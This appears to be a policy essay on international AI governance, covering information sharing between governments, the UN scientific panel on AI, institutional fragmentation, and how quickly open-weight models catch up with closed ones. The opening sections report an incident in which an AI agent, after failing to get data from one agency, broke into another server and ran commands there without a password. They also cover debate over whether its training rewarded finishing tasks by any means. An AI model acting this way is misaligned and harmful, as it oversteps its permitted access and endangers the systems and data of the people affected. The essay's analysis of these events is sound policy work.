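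Even a strict ban on sharing design information need not have stopped OpenAI's warning, because the email contained no design secrets. OpenAI wrote that a model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, had read some program files and settings, and had created a small test file. It also wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. This was enough information for the agency to find and fix the weakness.

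The Australian government might next want to know why an agent that failed to get data from one agency went on to attack another, and whether OpenAI's training had rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means. A ban could have made this harder to find out. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law under which to ask such questions about design decisions, though the government plans to introduce one in 2027.

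Australia was also a single case. The UN panel points out in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that no one country or organisation sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. If three governments each learn of one odd break-in and tell nobody, none of them has reason to think agents are breaking in regularly.

### The panel that Huq thought might be impossible

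Huq thought fragmentation might make an intergovernmental panel on AI impossible. The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel in August 2025, 17 months after his article. The panel has 40 members, including two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian.

The panel has worked quickly. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, and a full one is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). On 21 September it published its brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, about two months after the events. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026) presents the main finding, that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The panel added that a local failure of this kind could cross borders, and suggested incident reporting in aviation and medicine as a possible model.

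Events have gone against Huq on this point, since the UN's AI panel already does much of what Suleyman and Schmidt wanted from the body they proposed. Huq could reply that he wrote about an intergovernmental panel, and that the AI panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, whereas the members of the UN's climate panel are governments.

His prediction that information would become harder to gather has held up better, though not for the reason he gave. So far, governments lack information more because companies choose not to share it than because other governments forbid them to. The panel's preliminary report says that despite some legal duties to disclose, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The report also calls some countries' AI laws "fundamentally contradictory", but this overstates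 the conflict over disclosure, since a developer can meet the European, Chinese and Californian duties at once.

The panel has no known right to confidential files. For the Hugging Face brief, it used the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the independent evaluation group METR, and other research. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio also leads, has no known right to confidential files either. It reviews published research, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. The UN panel cites it for several findings, including the one about developers' goodwill.

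International scientific panels can learn less from public evidence about AI than about the climate. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but only the developer of a closed model knows which behaviours it rewarded in training. Companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. The mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI also excludes military AI, so the panel cannot examine some of the uses that governments are most secretive about.

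Tucker, Dignum and Ericson's *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) objects that the panel's Hugging Face brief treated a company's failure as a fault in the model. The three researchers argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because it had a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. The panel puts more weight on training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. OpenAI's training records, including the exact rewards, are missing from this debate and would help show how much the training and the test set-up each contributed. They would not end the disagreement, because the critics also want liability law to play a larger part whatever the technical cause.

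Some of the same critics had already questioned the panel's independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the July report did not settle how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. Access to confidential files would make this more pressing, because outsiders could no longer check the panel's conclusions against its evidence.

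### One institution or several

Some scholars see advantages in having several sets of institutions, because different governments can try different rules, learn which work and notice one another's mistakes. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to weigh this view against the case for a single international body.

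Their evidence for a central body comes largely from trade. The WTO gave its members common principles and became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided measures that might clash with its rules. Environmental agreements had no central body, and some worked against each other. From 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Attending meetings of many separate bodies also costs more than attending those of one, which is hardest on poor countries and campaign groups.

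However, central bodies are slow to set up and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. A body with strict rules may also fail to attract the countries that matter most, while one that every country joins may be able to require very little of its members. The UN's AI panel, for example, has American and Chinese members but no power to demand documents.

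Cihon and his co-authors think a well-designed central body could be better than the present patchwork, but a badly designed one could be worse because it would block other attempts at governance. They recommend watching whether separate bodies contradict one another, whether they coordinate, and whether anyone fills the gaps. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected several overlapping regimes for AI and argued that governments would have to manage the differences between them.

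The record of 2026 is mixed by those standards. The testing institutes have coordinated on joint exercises, but no international body was responsible for making sure Australia heard about the Medicare breach.

Cihon and his co-authors use "fragmentation" to mean a patchwork of international bodies with different members, remits and often rules, whereas Huq was writing about national laws that stop information from being shared. The case for variety does not extend to such laws, because governments can learn from one another's experiments only if they know the results. In the example of the three regulators, running different tests helped only when they shared the findings. If the EU asks about objectives while Britain tests models before release, they may well catch different faults, but they need to be able to tell each other what they find.

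Variety also works less well if countries have to choose one camp. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) describes two rival groups. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. In July 2026 China gathered 29 countries in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Neither is a settled bloc yet, but the American government has reportedly warned countries that signed its AI Opportunity Statement that they cannot join both, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Without shared members, it would be harder for findings to pass from one group to the other.

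### How long secrecy protects anything

A government that keeps a model's design secret may be protecting something others will soon have anyway. One way to estimate how soon is to measure how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed models.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

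Other measures give different answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of general ability.

| Source | What it compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, earlier estimate | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
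| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| The same | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The last comparison, published on the forum LessWrong, also found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, while AISI found it was shrinking. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests may be a better guide. AISI's result covers only cyber abilities, and the institute does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In all of these estimates, though, the lead lasted less than a year.

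A sharing ban can achieve less when open models catch up with closed ones, but it is not pointless. An open model that matches a closed one's score may have used a different method, so the closed model's method can stay secret for longer and remain commercially valuable. Some open models may also have caught up by copying closed models' answers, which keeping technical files secret would not prevent.

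Delaying disclosure instead of banning it, a compromise that a short lead might suggest to governments, would be a problem for regulators because developers replace their models so quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and had replaced it twice by 5 December. If the United States had made developers wait six months after each release before sending the technical file to a foreign regulator, the AI Office would still have been waiting for the Mythos 5 file on that date.

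A delay in sharing a finding about danger does more harm than a delay in sharing a training method. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards. An allied government that had to wait six months for a finding about a closed model's hacking abilities could receive the warning after an open model with similar abilities was available to download.
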